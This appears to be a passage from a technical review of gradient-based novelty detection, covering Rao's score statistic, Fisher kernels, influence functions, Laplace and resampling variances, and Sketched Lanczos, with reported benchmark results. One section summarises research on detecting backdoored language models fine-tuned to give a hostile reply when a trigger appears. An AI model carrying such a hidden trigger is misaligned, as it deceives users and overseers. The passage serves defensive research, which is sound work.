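Suppose the only unknown parameter of the 100-dimensional Gaussian is its variance v, with a fitted value of 1. At a distance r from the origin, the log density is −50 log v − r²/(2v) plus a constant, so the score at v = 1 is (r² − 100)/2. Under the model, r² has mean 100 and variance 200, which makes F equal to 50. The statistic is therefore

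R(x) = (r² − 100)² / 200.

Typical points score 1 on average. The origin, which has the highest density, scores 50, and so does a point with r² = 200. In this model, the score ranks points the same way as the typicality test.

The result changes if the unknown parameter is the mean. The score is then x itself, F is the identity matrix, and R(x) = r². Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, point out that this version gives the origin a value of zero and so fails to detect it. If both the mean and the variance are unknown, the two statistics add up, giving the origin a value of 50, while typical points average 101. The 100 mean parameters outweigh the single variance parameter that detected the origin. A large network could have the same problem on a much larger scale.

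### The Fisher kernel

Jaakkola and Haussler (1998), in *Exploiting generative models in discriminative classifiers*, used the same gradient to compare inputs. Their Fisher kernel is

K(x, x′) = s(x)^T F^-1 s(x′),

so Rao's statistic is the kernel of an input with itself. The kernel does not depend on how one parameterises the model. Measuring a weight in different units changes s and F in ways that cancel out.

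One of their experiments shows how much a gradient can add to a likelihood. The task was to recognise splice sites, the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of a gene, in DNA fragments of 25 letters. They deliberately chose a generative model that gave every possible fragment the same probability, so its likelihood could not distinguish any two fragments. Its gradient still encoded which letter stood at each position, and a classifier using the Fisher kernel of this model consistently beat two better generative models.

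Jaakkola and Haussler also remark that F stops mattering with enough data, and they left it out of an experiment on proteins. Their argument relies on a classifier that learns from labelled examples how much to weight each direction. A novelty detector has no such labels, so the choice of matrix matters more.

### Novelty in well-constrained directions

Rao's statistic can be split up by the eigenvectors u_j of F, with eigenvalues φ_j:

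R(x) = Σ_j (u_j^T s(x))² / φ_j.

Each term in the statistic averages 1 for inputs drawn from the model. If φ_j is 100, the gradient's component along u_j is typically about 10 in size, and an input with a component of 50 adds 25 to the statistic. A local ensemble would discard such a direction because the training data constrain the parameters tightly along it, but here it can be the main evidence of novelty.

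The Gaussian with unknown variance has no flat directions, so a local ensemble would give every input a score of zero. With 10,000 training points and a flat prior, the Laplace variance of the log density at the origin would be only 0.005, which means the density there is almost certain. The Fisher-weighted gradient size still correctly marks the origin as unusual, because it measures how badly an input fits the model rather than how much the input's density varies across plausible models.

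### A layer-by-layer approximation

Dauncey and colleagues used Glow, a normalising flow with about 44 million weights. Storing its Fisher matrix F would take 7,700 terabytes, so they examined only small parts of it. They chose up to 50 weights from each of two layers of a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, and estimated the matrix for those weights from 1,024 images generated by the model. On average, the diagonal entries were about five times as large as the off-diagonal ones. They therefore replaced each layer's block of F with a multiple of the identity matrix, which reduces Rao's statistic for that layer to the squared length of its gradient.

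This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a large matrix has far more entries off the diagonal than on it. In a layer with 1,000 weights, if every off-diagonal entry were a fifth of the diagonal ones, the largest eigenvalue would be about 250 times the others. A multiple of the identity would be a poor approximation along that eigenvector. The approximation also requires the diagonal entries within a layer to be similar to each other, which their size relative to the off-diagonal entries does not establish.

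Gradient lengths differ between layers by orders of magnitude, so a few layers would dominate the length of the whole gradient. To avoid this, Dauncey and colleagues compute the squared length f_j for each layer j and take its logarithm. Theory predicts that these logarithms are roughly normally distributed for familiar inputs. Using familiar images held out from training, they estimate each layer's mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j. The score of a new input is the negative log of the joint density, treating the layers as independent:

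score(x) = Σ_j (log f_j − μ_j)² / (2σ_j²) + constant.

The unknown multiple in each layer's Fisher approximation shifts log f_j and μ_j equally, so it cancels. Neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, but the correlation weakens quickly with distance.

Dauncey and colleagues base the method on the intuition that novel inputs have large gradients, but their formula also treats unusually small gradients as a sign of novelty. This helps in the Gaussian example. If the mean and the variance were separate layers, the origin would have a gradient of exactly zero in the mean layer, and the score would flag it.

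### Results on 20 pairs of datasets

They trained models on five sets of small colour images: house numbers, celebrity faces, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and a reduced-resolution ImageNet. They tested how well each model rejected images from the other four sets, which gave 20 pairs of datasets for each type of model. Besides Glow and a VAE, they tested diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Computing the usual likelihood bound for a diffusion model took about a minute per image, so they used only the term for the last denoising step.

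The table gives the AUROC averaged over the 20 pairs. In the tests with five images, all five are known to come from the same source, and the detector adds up their gradients.

| Model | Images per test | Layer-wise gradients | Typicality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 1 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Glow | 5 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion | 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Diffusion | 5 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| VAE | 1 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

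With Glow and single images, the gradient method beat typicality on 17 of the 20 pairs. With diffusion models, each method did better on ten pairs. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the pair that made the likelihood failure well known, the gradient method with diffusion models scored 0.557 and typicality scored 0.901. Combining the gradients of five images helps because the gradients of familiar inputs average roughly zero and partly cancel, while those of novel inputs have a consistent component that accumulates.

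Training on varied images made detection harder. The Glow model trained on ImageNet gave an AUROC of 0.44 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.30 for faces. Dauncey and colleagues reply that a detector should not have to separate CIFAR-10 from ImageNet, because there is no meaningful boundary between them. That is reasonable for CIFAR-10, but it doesn't explain why faces usually scored as more familiar than ImageNet's own images.

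They acknowledge that they tested only images and compared their method only with typicality. They don't claim to outperform other approximations to Rao's statistic. They attribute the poor VAE results to a model that generated poor images, and conclude that detection depends mainly on how well the model has learned its data.

### Other approximations and combined tests

Bergamin and colleagues estimate one value of F for each weight from the training data and compute a single statistic for the whole model. They combine Rao's statistic with typicality because the two can fail on different inputs. Each test's p-value is the share of held-out familiar images with a statistic at least as large as the input's. Fisher's method then adds the logarithms of the p-values and multiplies the sum by −2. If the tests are independent, two p-values of 0.05 combine into one of about 0.017. An operator can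 use such p-values to limit the expected share of false alarms among flagged inputs.

The experiments covered five models on each of three pairs of datasets, testing one image at a time. For models trained on pictures of clothing, Rao's statistic detected handwritten digits with an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.96, and combining it with typicality improved the AUROC for three of the five models. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the novel data, no method reached an AUROC of 0.60.

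In their results for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the unweighted length of the gradient beat the Fisher-weighted statistic on all five models (0.78 to 0.86 against 0.64 to 0.79). But the unweighted length failed badly when the two datasets swapped roles, so it is not a reliable replacement. Bergamin and colleagues suspect that a diagonal matrix is too crude for models with many parameters. Dauncey and colleagues add that the small constant used to avoid division by zero can erase the contribution of layers with tiny gradients.

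A more detailed approximation of the Fisher matrix may help. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) arrive at the same statistic by asking how much the model would improve if it also trained on the new input. They use Kronecker factors for each layer, standardise the layers' statistics and take the largest. With a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.081 with the likelihood to 0.907. With Glow it reached 0.940, compared with 0.875 for Dauncey and colleagues and at most 0.794 for the weighted statistic of Bergamin and colleagues. The three groups trained their own models and combined the layers differently, so the more detailed approximation may not explain the higher AUROC. The method also has weak spots, such as an AUROC of only 0.562 for handwritten digits with a Glow model trained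 on clothing.

### Partly trained models

In *OOD Detection with immature Models*, Montazeran and Köthe (2025) applied the layer-wise score of Dauncey and colleagues to Glow models at different stages of training. For models trained on house numbers, the AUROC for single images on four novel datasets was between 0.956 and 0.985 after ten epochs (passes through the data), but between 0.909 and 0.938 after 250. Stopping early did not always help, and the best stage varied from the first epoch to the 150th, so choosing it without examples of novel data would be difficult.

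These results fit poorly with the theory, because Rao's statistic assumes the parameters are at their maximum-likelihood values. They also conflict with the idea that a better generative model makes a better detector. Montazeran and Köthe conclude that the score relies mainly on low-level features such as colours and textures, which a network learns early.

For a Glow model fully trained on ImageNet, they report an AUROC of 0.9996 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.9998 for faces, whereas Dauncey and colleagues found 0.44 and 0.30 with the same score. The content of the images can hardly explain near-perfect separation of CIFAR-10 from ImageNet. Dauncey and colleagues warn that even the resizing algorithm can change results, so a difference in resizing or similar processing is a plausible cause.

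### Diffusion and language models since 2025

Recent work on diffusion models often uses "score" to mean a different gradient, that of the log density with respect to the input. *Geometry over Density* (2026) and *SCOPED* (2025) use this gradient to detect novel images. SCOPED divides the gradient's squared length by the curvature of the log density. For the 100-dimensional Gaussian, this ratio is r²/100, which is close to 1 for typical points and zero at the origin. *EigenScore* (2025) instead uses the covariance of the denoised image. None of these detectors needs gradients with respect to the weights.

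Other work does use Fisher information about a diffusion model's weights, but to judge the images or time series that the model generates. Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, compute a Laplace variance for each generated sample from a random subset of weights across the network. They argue that the last layer alone is not enough. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) relies on that layer. In one of that paper's models, the last layer contains about 14,000 of the 421 million weights.

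*From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to tell whether a passage was in a language model's pretraining data. The method attaches LoRA corrections to the model, computes the loss gradient for the passage and summarises the gradient's size, location and concentration, without using a Fisher matrix. Passages from the pretraining data had smaller and more concentrated gradients than other passages. A small classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds reached an AUROC of 0.96 for LLaMA-7B on the WikiMIA benchmark. AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.68 when the classifier was trained on one dataset and tested on another.

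A passage can be absent from the training data and still resemble it closely, so membership in the data is not the same as familiarity. On a benchmark where passages inside and outside the training data come from similar distributions, the method's AUROC for ordinary web text was at most 0.59. Part of its success elsewhere may therefore come from differences in the kind of text. A novelty detector is meant to detect those differences, but this method needs labelled examples of unfamiliar text to do so.

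## Influence of a hypothetical training example

Suppose a model predicts the price of a house, and someone then adds that house to the training data with its true price and retrains the model. The prediction would barely change if the training data already contained many similar houses, but would move most of the way to the true price if it contained none. Under the influence interpretation, the size of this hypothetical change measures novelty. Choi and colleagues reached Rao's statistic by a similar argument for generative models, which need no label for the input. For a model that predicts labels, the size of the change also depends on the input's label, which is unknown.

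### Influence in regression and in neural networks

In 1977 the statistician R. Dennis Cook studied which observations have the greatest effect on a linear regression, by asking how the result changes when one of them is left out. No refitting is necessary, because the change follows from two numbers. One is the error r, the prediction minus the recorded label. The other is the leverage h, the rate at which the fitted value follows the observation's own label. With a leverage of 0.2, raising the label by 10 raises the fitted value by 2. Leaving the observation out changes the prediction there by

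r h / (1 − h).

Leverage depends on the inputs but not on the labels, and it is high for observations far from the rest. In the three-weight model with α = 1, each of the two training inputs has a leverage of 0.87, so leaving one out would change the model's prediction for it by 6.7 times its error.

A neural network has no such formula. The influence function, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces to Hampel's work on robust statistics in 1974, replaces removal with a very small change in how much one example counts. At a minimum, the gradients of the loss and the penalty balance. Counting example i slightly more, by a factor of 1 + ε, upsets the balance by ε times its loss gradient. The weights must then move by about −ε (Hessian)^-1 (loss gradient) to restore it. With G + αI as the curvature, the effect on the prediction at x, per unit of ε, is

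influence of i on x = −g(x)^T (G + αI)^-1 (loss gradient at i).

Koh and Liang applied influence functions to deep networks in 2017. Influence functions are now a standard tool for data attribution, which means tracing a prediction back to the training examples that shaped it.

Retraining a deep network with a different random seed gives a different network, so retraining has no single outcome. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore study how the data affect the distribution of retrained networks. They found that influence functions are a limiting case of this approach, without the usual assumption that the loss is convex.

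### Adding the new input to a linear regression

For linear regression with unit noise, the effect of adding an example can be derived exactly. Write A for G + αI. The trained weights w* satisfy A w* = Σ y_i x_i. Adding an example (x, y) adds x x^T to the matrix on the left and y x to the sum on the right, so the new weights satisfy

(A + x x^T) w_new = A w* + y x.

Subtracting (A + x x^T) w* from both sides gives

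(A + x x^T)(w_new − w*) = (y − x^T w*) x.

The number in brackets on the right is the surprise, the gap between the label and the old prediction. Now try a weight change of the form c A^-1 x. The left side becomes c (1 + v) x, where v = x^T A^-1 x, so c must be the surprise divided by 1 + v. Multiplying the weight change by x^T gives the change in the prediction:

change = surprise × v / (1 + v).

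Since the gradient of a linear model is the input, v is exactly the Laplace variance. If v is 0.01, the prediction moves about 1% of the way to the label, and if v is 0.5, it moves a third of the way. For the novel input (1, 0, 2) in the three-weight model, v is 4.13 and the prediction moves 81% of the way. A second copy of the training input (3, 1, 0) would move its prediction 47% of the way, which is a lot for a familiar input, because this model was trained on only two examples.

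The fraction v/(1 + v) is also the leverage that the new example would have if it were added to the training set. It rises with v, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the Laplace variance. In linear regression, the Bayesian and influence interpretations therefore lead to the same detector, with the same dependence on α.

The influence function instead estimates the change as surprise × v, which would be exact if the prediction kept moving at its initial rate as the new example's weight rose from 0 to 1. For v = 0.01 the error is negligible. For v = 0.5 the estimate is half the surprise instead of a third, and for (1, 0, 2) it is more than four times the surprise, so the prediction would overshoot the label. The estimate still ranks inputs correctly, but its size is least reliable for the most novel ones.

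Because the surprise is unknown, the simplest option is to leave it out and score inputs by v or v/(1 + v). Another option is to average over labels drawn from the model's predictive distribution. Their squared distance from the prediction averages 1 + v, where 1 comes from the noise and v from uncertainty about the weights, so the squared change in the prediction averages v²/(1 + v). This also rises with v, so it ranks inputs the same way. The model's own prediction cannot serve as the label, because the surprise would then always be zero.

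### Trying every label

A classifier has a limited number of labels, so a detector can try each one on a new input. *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bibas, Feder and Hassner, 2021) does this with a method called pNML. For each label, it adds the new input to the training data with that label, refits the model and records the probability the refitted model gives that label. The score, called the regret, is the logarithm of the sum of these probabilities. If no label changes the model much, the recorded probabilities stay close to the original ones, which sum to 1, so the regret is near zero. The sum is much larger, and the regret higher, if the model readily fits whichever label it is given.

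Refitting a deep network for every label would take far too long, so Bibas and colleagues update only the last layer and treat the update as a linear regression on the features. The surprise for a class with probability p is −log p, and the logit of that class rises by

−log p × v/(1 + v).

This is the regression formula with v computed from the features and no penalty. If part of the feature vector lies outside the span of the training features, v is infinite and the fraction is 1.

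The regret combines novelty with confidence, but a novel input can still have high regret when the prediction is confident. For a ten-class prediction with 99% confidence and the remaining 1% spread evenly over the other classes, the refitted probabilities sum to 1.004 if the fraction v/(1 + v) is 0.05, and to 4.02 if it is 0.9. Bibas and colleagues say that a fully confident prediction has zero regret wherever the input lies. Their formula gives zero regret only if the fraction is below 1, and the regret falls slowly as confidence rises if the fraction is close to 1.

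Bibas and colleagues tested the regret on 74 combinations of networks, familiar data and novel data, and it improved on existing detectors in nearly all of them. With a DenseNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC for house numbers was 0.962, compared with 0.826 for plain confidence. For a ResNet-34 the figures were 0.909 and 0.793. Many of the novel sets were random noise or photographs that had been cropped or resized, and no test measured whether a CIFAR-10 network could reject CIFAR-100 images, a harder task. The method also needed every feature vector to be scaled to length 1, a step that does not come from the theory. Novel images tended to have shorter feature vectors than familiar ones, which would otherwise have lowered their regret.

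Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, included pNML in a larger comparison. They found that detectors that rely on class prototypes or decision boundaries did better when the network's features clustered tightly by class, while gradient-based detectors did better when the clustering was weaker.

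### The Memory-Perturbation Equation

*The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows that the algebraic link between influence and posterior variance extends beyond linear regression. A posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood of each training example, so dividing the posterior by an example's likelihood removes that example. For a Gaussian posterior and a Gaussian-shaped likelihood, this division becomes a subtraction of the example's contributions to the precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance) and to the precision matrix times the mean. In linear regression, an example (x, y) contributes x x^T to the first and y x to the second, the same terms as in the derivation above.

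Nickl and colleagues extend this to deep networks by using an earlier result that many training algorithms can be written as a sequence of approximate posteriors, each simple enough to allow the subtraction. Each example's contribution is then its natural gradient, a gradient multiplied by the inverse Fisher matrix of the distribution over weights. The Memory-Perturbation Equation estimates the effect of removing a group of examples as the sum of their natural gradients times the learning rate. With a Laplace posterior and a learning rate of 1, the equation gives the ordinary influence function.

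For squared error and cross-entropy, the loss gradient is the prediction gradient times the prediction error. Substituting this into the influence function gives

change in the prediction at example i after removing it ≈ error × variance.

A network is therefore most sensitive to the examples that it predicts badly and is also uncertain about. The steps that are exact for linear regression become approximations for deep networks:

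| Step | Linear regression | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian posterior | exact | Laplace approximation |
| Training has reached a minimum | solved exactly | often not true |
| Average derivatives over the posterior | exact | replaced by their values at the trained weights |
| Curvature after removing the example | updated | left unchanged |
| Effect of the weight change on the output | exactly linear | linear approximation |
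| Curvature matrix | complete | Kronecker-factored or diagonal in the experiments |

Nickl and colleagues removed individual training examples, retrained the networks and compared the actual changes with their estimates. On three datasets, the estimated and actual changes ranked the examples in roughly the same order. Most examples had almost no effect, while the most influential ones were often ambiguous or possibly mislabelled. The estimates also predicted how test loss would vary with the strength of the weight penalty. Their accuracy depended on the curvature matrix. For networks trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, estimates using a diagonal matrix predicted test loss during training poorly, and those using a Kronecker-factored matrix did better.

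None of these experiments scores novel inputs; all of them use examples from the training set. The closest one estimates the loss after a whole class of clothing is removed from the training data, but the estimate starts from a network that has already learned the class. Accurate estimates for removing examples are also weak evidence that the method works for adding novel inputs. The product of error and variance underestimates the effect of removing an example (exactly error × h/(1 − h) in linear regression) and overestimates the effect of adding one. Both estimates are close when the variance is small, as it probably is for most training examples, but a novel input may have a large variance.

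### Summing the influence of all training examples

Influence and variance are linked in a second way. The prediction for a new input might vary if the training data were a different sample from the same source, rather than the same data with the new input added. The bootstrap estimates this variation by repeatedly drawing n examples at random, with replacement, from the n training examples and retraining on each draw. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, use influence functions to avoid the retraining.

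Let I_i be the influence of training example i on the prediction at x. If the example appears c_i times in a new sample, the prediction changes by about

Σ_i (c_i − 1) I_i.

Each count c_i has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 − 1/n, and any two counts have a covariance of −1/n. The variance of the change is therefore

Σ_i I_i² − (Σ_i I_i)² / n.

Schulam and Saria drop the second term because 1/n becomes small. That is not enough by itself, since there are about n² covariances of this size. However, the term does vanish if the training gradients sum to zero, as they do at a minimum of the unpenalized loss. The remaining term is the sum of squared influences, which statisticians call the infinitesimal jackknife.

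Substituting the formula for influence gives

resampling variance = g(x)^T (G + αI)^-1 E (G + αI)^-1 g(x),

where E is the sum over training examples of the loss gradient times its own transpose. E is the empirical Fisher matrix, summed instead of averaged. If E equals G + αI, one of the inverses cancels and the result is the Laplace variance. For squared error with unit noise, this is roughly true if the squared training errors average 1 regardless of the input and α is small compared with the eigenvalues. The two variances then agree even though one describes a belief about the weights and the other describes the effect of drawing new data.

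The resampling variance uses the errors that actually occurred, whereas the Laplace variance for squared error ignores their size. This gives the resampling variance an advantage if the model is wrong about the noise. It can be written as a sum over training examples of each example's squared error times a measure of its similarity to x, so a prediction becomes less certain if the model fits similar training examples badly.

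### Where the resampling variance fails

Suppose that the errors do match the noise, so that E equals G. Splitting both variances by the eigenvectors u_j of G, with eigenvalues γ_j, gives

Laplace variance = Σ_j (u_j^T g(x))² / (γ_j + α),

resampling variance = Σ_j (u_j^T g(x))² γ_j / (γ_j + α)².

Each term of the resampling variance is the Laplace term multiplied by γ_j/(γ_j + α). This factor is close to 1 in directions that the data constrain tightly and zero in directions orthogonal to every training gradient, where the Laplace term is largest.

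In the three-weight model with α = 1 and errors of size 1, the sum of squared influences is 0.76 at the training input (3, 1, 0) and 0.11 at the novel input (1, 0, 2). The Laplace variances are 0.87 and 4.13, so the resampling variance ranks the two inputs in the opposite order. This happens because the third feature is zero in every resampled dataset, so the penalty sets w3 to zero in every refitted model, even though the data contain no information about w3.

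The difference between the two variances is α/(γ_j + α)² for each unit of squared gradient along u_j. If the true weights follow the prior, this is the average squared bias that the penalty introduces by pulling the weights towards zero. Resampling misses this bias because it measures only how much the estimate varies, and every resampled fit shares the bias.

Because E is an empirical Fisher matrix, the resampling variance also shrinks with the training errors. Halving every error divides the variance by four, and a perfect fit makes it zero at every input. This is misleading. For example, if a parabola passes through two training points, removing one leaves the training loss at zero, so the influence function predicts no change, even though many other curves pass through the remaining point. Large networks are especially prone to this problem because they can often fit their training data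 almost perfectly. The Laplace variance for squared error does not have this problem.

Schulam and Saria argue that their score is low where there are many similar training examples and high where there are few. This follows from the formula only for inputs with some similarity to the training data. If the new gradient is perpendicular to all the training gradients, every similarity is zero, and the prediction appears perfectly certain.

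Their experiments would not have revealed the problem, because they tested for large errors on held-out data, not for novel inputs. They trained small networks on eight regression datasets and used several scores to predict which errors would exceed a threshold. For most datasets and thresholds, their score did better than the Laplace approximation, a density estimate of the inputs and a resampling method without curvature. The Laplace baseline may have been at a disadvantage because, as in the experiments by Sharma and colleagues, it sampled weights and ran the full network instead of using the linearised variance. *Discriminative Jackknife* (2020) uses higher-order influence functions to put intervals around predictions, and it also tests on held-out regression data whether those intervals reveal large errors.

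Madras and colleagues, in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, object to inverting the Hessian in both resampling scores and the Laplace variance. Without a penalty, both variances do become very large in directions with small but nonzero eigenvalues. With a penalty, however, the Laplace term rises to its value under the prior as an eigenvalue approaches zero, while the resampling term falls to zero. The paper's formula for influence obscures this difference because it equates a vector, the change in the weights, with a single number.

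### Lack of influence as a sign of novelty

If an input's gradient has little in common with any training gradient, no training example has much influence on the network's prediction for that input. This lack of influence makes the resampling variance misleadingly low, but a detector can also use it as evidence of novelty. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani do this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), using a set of trusted examples on which the network is known to behave normally. They want to detect outputs that come from unusual processing inside the network. Their main test case is the backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a network's behaviour when the input contains a trigger.

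Their method makes many small random changes to the weights, drawn from a distribution that favours weights with a low loss. After each change, it records the loss on the new input, with the network's original prediction as the label, and the loss on every trusted example. It then computes the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example. A low correlation with the trusted set marks the input as anomalous. Under a Laplace approximation, the covariance of two losses is approximately

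(loss gradient at x)^T Σ (loss gradient at z),

where Σ is the covariance of the weights and z is a trusted example. Apart from its sign, this is the influence of z on the loss at x. Dividing by the two standard deviations turns it into a correlation and removes the effect of gradient length.

In the three-weight model with α = 1, using prediction gradients, the novel input (1, 0, 2) has a correlation of 0.17 with the training input (3, 1, 0), while the distant input (30, 10, 0) has a correlation of 1. A detector based on this correlation would therefore classify (30, 10, 0) as familiar, although its Laplace variance is 87.

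Keenan and colleagues also tested the method on a standard benchmark for novel images. For this test, they replaced the loss with the divergence between the network's outputs before and after each weight change, because a novel image may not have one clearly predicted class. "Near" novel images resemble the training data more than "far" ones do. The table gives AUROC.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
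|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence, one image at a time | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Influence, all test images together | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Nearest neighbours on features | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |

When images were scored one at a time, influence did worse than nearest neighbours in all four columns and beat confidence in only one. The version that uses all the test images together was best on far images. It can group similar novel images together, but an operator who must judge each input as it arrives could not use it.

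*SG-OIF* (Rao, Jiang and Xu, 2025) reports better results for a method that tracks influence during training, with an average AUROC of 0.891 over four image datasets, compared with 0.869 for nearest neighbours. But the paper's formulas score training examples, and its main text does not explain how to score a new image, so it is hard to tell whether influence accounts for the result.

Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Gemma 2 (2 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), to give a fixed hostile reply to prompts containing a trigger. Their influence method separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every setting. The other detectors did worst when the trigger was a biography describing the user as a software engineer. In that setting, the best detector based on the model's internal activations reached 0.761, compared with 0.982 for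 the influence method.

These prompts are not strictly novel inputs, because the models had seen many like them during fine-tuning and only the trusted set lacked them. The method also computes the loss on the model's own reply, which was always the same sentence for triggered prompts, so the reply itself may have made them easy to detect. Another experiment avoids this problem with a model that had learned to judge sums correctly for a character called Alice and by a faulty rule for one called Bob, answering "True" or "False" for both. With only Alice's examples in the trusted set, the version of the method that uses all the test inputs together separated Bob's examples from Alice's perfectly. This shows that influence can reflect how a model reaches an answer, but Bob's examples were not novel either, since they were also in the training data.

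The method is also slow. Keenan and colleagues report about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 for Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. In image tests, 250 weight changes worked almost as well as 2,000, so the time could probably be reduced. They suggest screening all inputs with a faster detector and computing influence only for the suspicious ones.

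## Which gradient directions count, and with what weight

Most of the scores described so far have the same form. Take the eigenvectors u_j of a matrix that summarises the training data, square the gradient's component along each one, multiply by a weight and add up:

score(x) = Σ_j weight_j × (u_j^T g(x))².

If the model has several outputs, the sum also runs over the rows of the Jacobian. The methods differ in which gradient they use, which matrix they take the directions from, and how the weight depends on the eigenvalue γ_j.

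| Score | Matrix that supplies the directions | Weight | A high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace variance | Gauss-Newton matrix | 1/(γ_j + α) | novel |
| Local ensemble | Hessian of the training loss | 0 for the m steepest directions, 1 for the rest | novel |
| Rao's statistic | Fisher matrix of a generative model | 1/γ_j | novel |
| Squared projection | covariance of class-mean gradients (GradPCA) or features (GradOrth) | 1 for the top k directions, 0 for the rest | familiar |

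Laplace variance and Rao's statistic have nearly the same weights. Programs that compute Rao's statistic usually add a small constant to γ_j to avoid dividing by zero, which gives the two formulas the same form. But the Gauss-Newton matrix in Laplace variance is a sum over training inputs, so ten times as much data makes its eigenvalues about ten times as large and cuts the variance in well-constrained directions to about a tenth. Rao's statistic stays about the same because the Fisher matrix is an average. Rao's statistic also uses the gradient of the input's log-likelihood, while Laplace variance uses the gradient of a prediction.

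The local ensemble and the squared projection have opposite weights. If both used the same matrix and the same number of directions, their scores would add up to the gradient's squared length. GradPCA also divides by the gradient's length, so its score doesn't depend on that length. A detector that gives every direction a weight of 1 scores inputs by gradient length alone.

The sum of squared influences estimates how much a prediction would vary under resampling. If the training errors match the noise, it gives direction j the weight γ_j/(γ_j + α)². Unlike the other weights here, this one is largest at an intermediate value, γ_j = α, and falls toward zero in both steep and flat directions.

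### From the residual to the gradient's length

Multiplying the Laplace variance by α does not change how it ranks inputs, and it makes the effect of α easier to see. The weight becomes α/(γ_j + α). In a direction with zero curvature this equals 1 for every α. In any other direction it tends to 0 as α shrinks. Therefore

α (G + αI)^-1 → I − U U^T as α → 0,

where the columns of U are all the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. The right-hand side is the projection that produces the residual, so in this limit the Laplace variance ranks inputs exactly as a local ensemble built from the same matrix would.

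In *Bayes without Underfitting*, Miani and colleagues show that the gap between the two matrices is at most α/(τ + α) in the scaling used here, where τ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of G. The gap is small only if α is far below τ, and τ can be tiny because the eigenvalues of a trained network fall towards zero without a clear break. A program that keeps only k eigenvectors treats all the other eigenvalues as zero, so α need only be far below the k-th largest eigenvalue. Practical versions of the two methods should therefore agree much more closely than exact ones.

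The prior precision α moves the Laplace variance between two simpler scores. When α is near 0, only unconstrained directions count. As α grows, every weight α/(γ_j + α) tends to 1, so the training data stop affecting the weights and the score becomes the squared length of the gradient.

### Four inputs, ranked differently

Suppose a model with three weights has G = diag(100, 1, 0), so that the data constrain the first weight tightly, the second loosely and the third not at all. The table lists scores for four gradients, with α = 1 and the subspace spanned by the first two directions.

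| Gradient | Laplace variance | Squared residual | Cosine with subspace | Projection length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.0099 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (10, 0, 1) | 1.99 | 1 | 0.995 | 10 |

The input with gradient (10, 0, 1) is the most novel of the four inputs by Laplace variance but the most familiar by projection length. Almost half of its variance, 0.99, comes from the first weight. Little uncertainty remains about that weight, but the prediction depends on it so strongly that it contributes nearly as much variance as the unconstrained third weight. The same large component counts as evidence of familiarity under projection length. Dividing the Laplace variance by the squared gradient length, 101, would reduce it to 0.02 and make this input the second most familiar.

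For the gradient (0, 1, 0), a cut-off loses information that the Laplace variance keeps. The data have halved the prior variance of the second weight, so the Laplace variance is 0.5. A local ensemble can only score this gradient 0 or 1. If it removes two directions, the score is 0 and the input looks as familiar as (1, 0, 0), and if it removes only one, the score is 1 and the input looks as novel as (0, 0, 1).

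The variances multiplied by α approach the squared residuals when α is small and the squared lengths when α is large. With α = 0.01, they are 0.0001, 0.0099, 1 and 1.01. With α = 10,000, they are 0.99, 1.00, 1 and 100, close to the squared lengths of 1, 1, 1 and 101.

The right ranking depends on the purpose. The first weight's contribution to (10, 0, 1) matters for estimating how far the prediction might be off, but not for finding unusual gradient patterns. Experiments on real networks can show which choice detects novel inputs best, but they also have to approximate the matrix, usually by keeping a small number of directions.

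### How Sketched Lanczos saves memory

SCOD and local ensembles store all k directions in full, which limits them to a small k on large networks. Sketched Lanczos, introduced by Miani and colleagues in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, compresses the directions as it finds them. It weights the directions as local ensembles do, but takes them from the Gauss-Newton matrix instead of the Hessian.

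The program runs the Lanczos iteration without correcting each vector against all the earlier ones, so it holds only three vectors in memory at a time. Rounding errors make several of the vectors drift towards the same eigenvector, but together they still span roughly the right subspace. Miani and colleagues checked this on a network with 44,000 weights by comparing the iteration with and without the correction. After 40 steps, the two versions' projections onto the ten main directions differed by only 0.03 in spectral norm, whereas unrelated projections would differ by about 1.

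As soon as the program has computed a vector, it multiplies it by a random matrix S, which shortens it from p numbers to s, and discards the original. After k steps it makes the k short vectors perpendicular to one another and stores them as the columns of a matrix U_S. For a new input, it compresses the Jacobian with the same S and computes

score(x) = ‖J(x)‖² − ‖U_S^T S J(x)^T‖².

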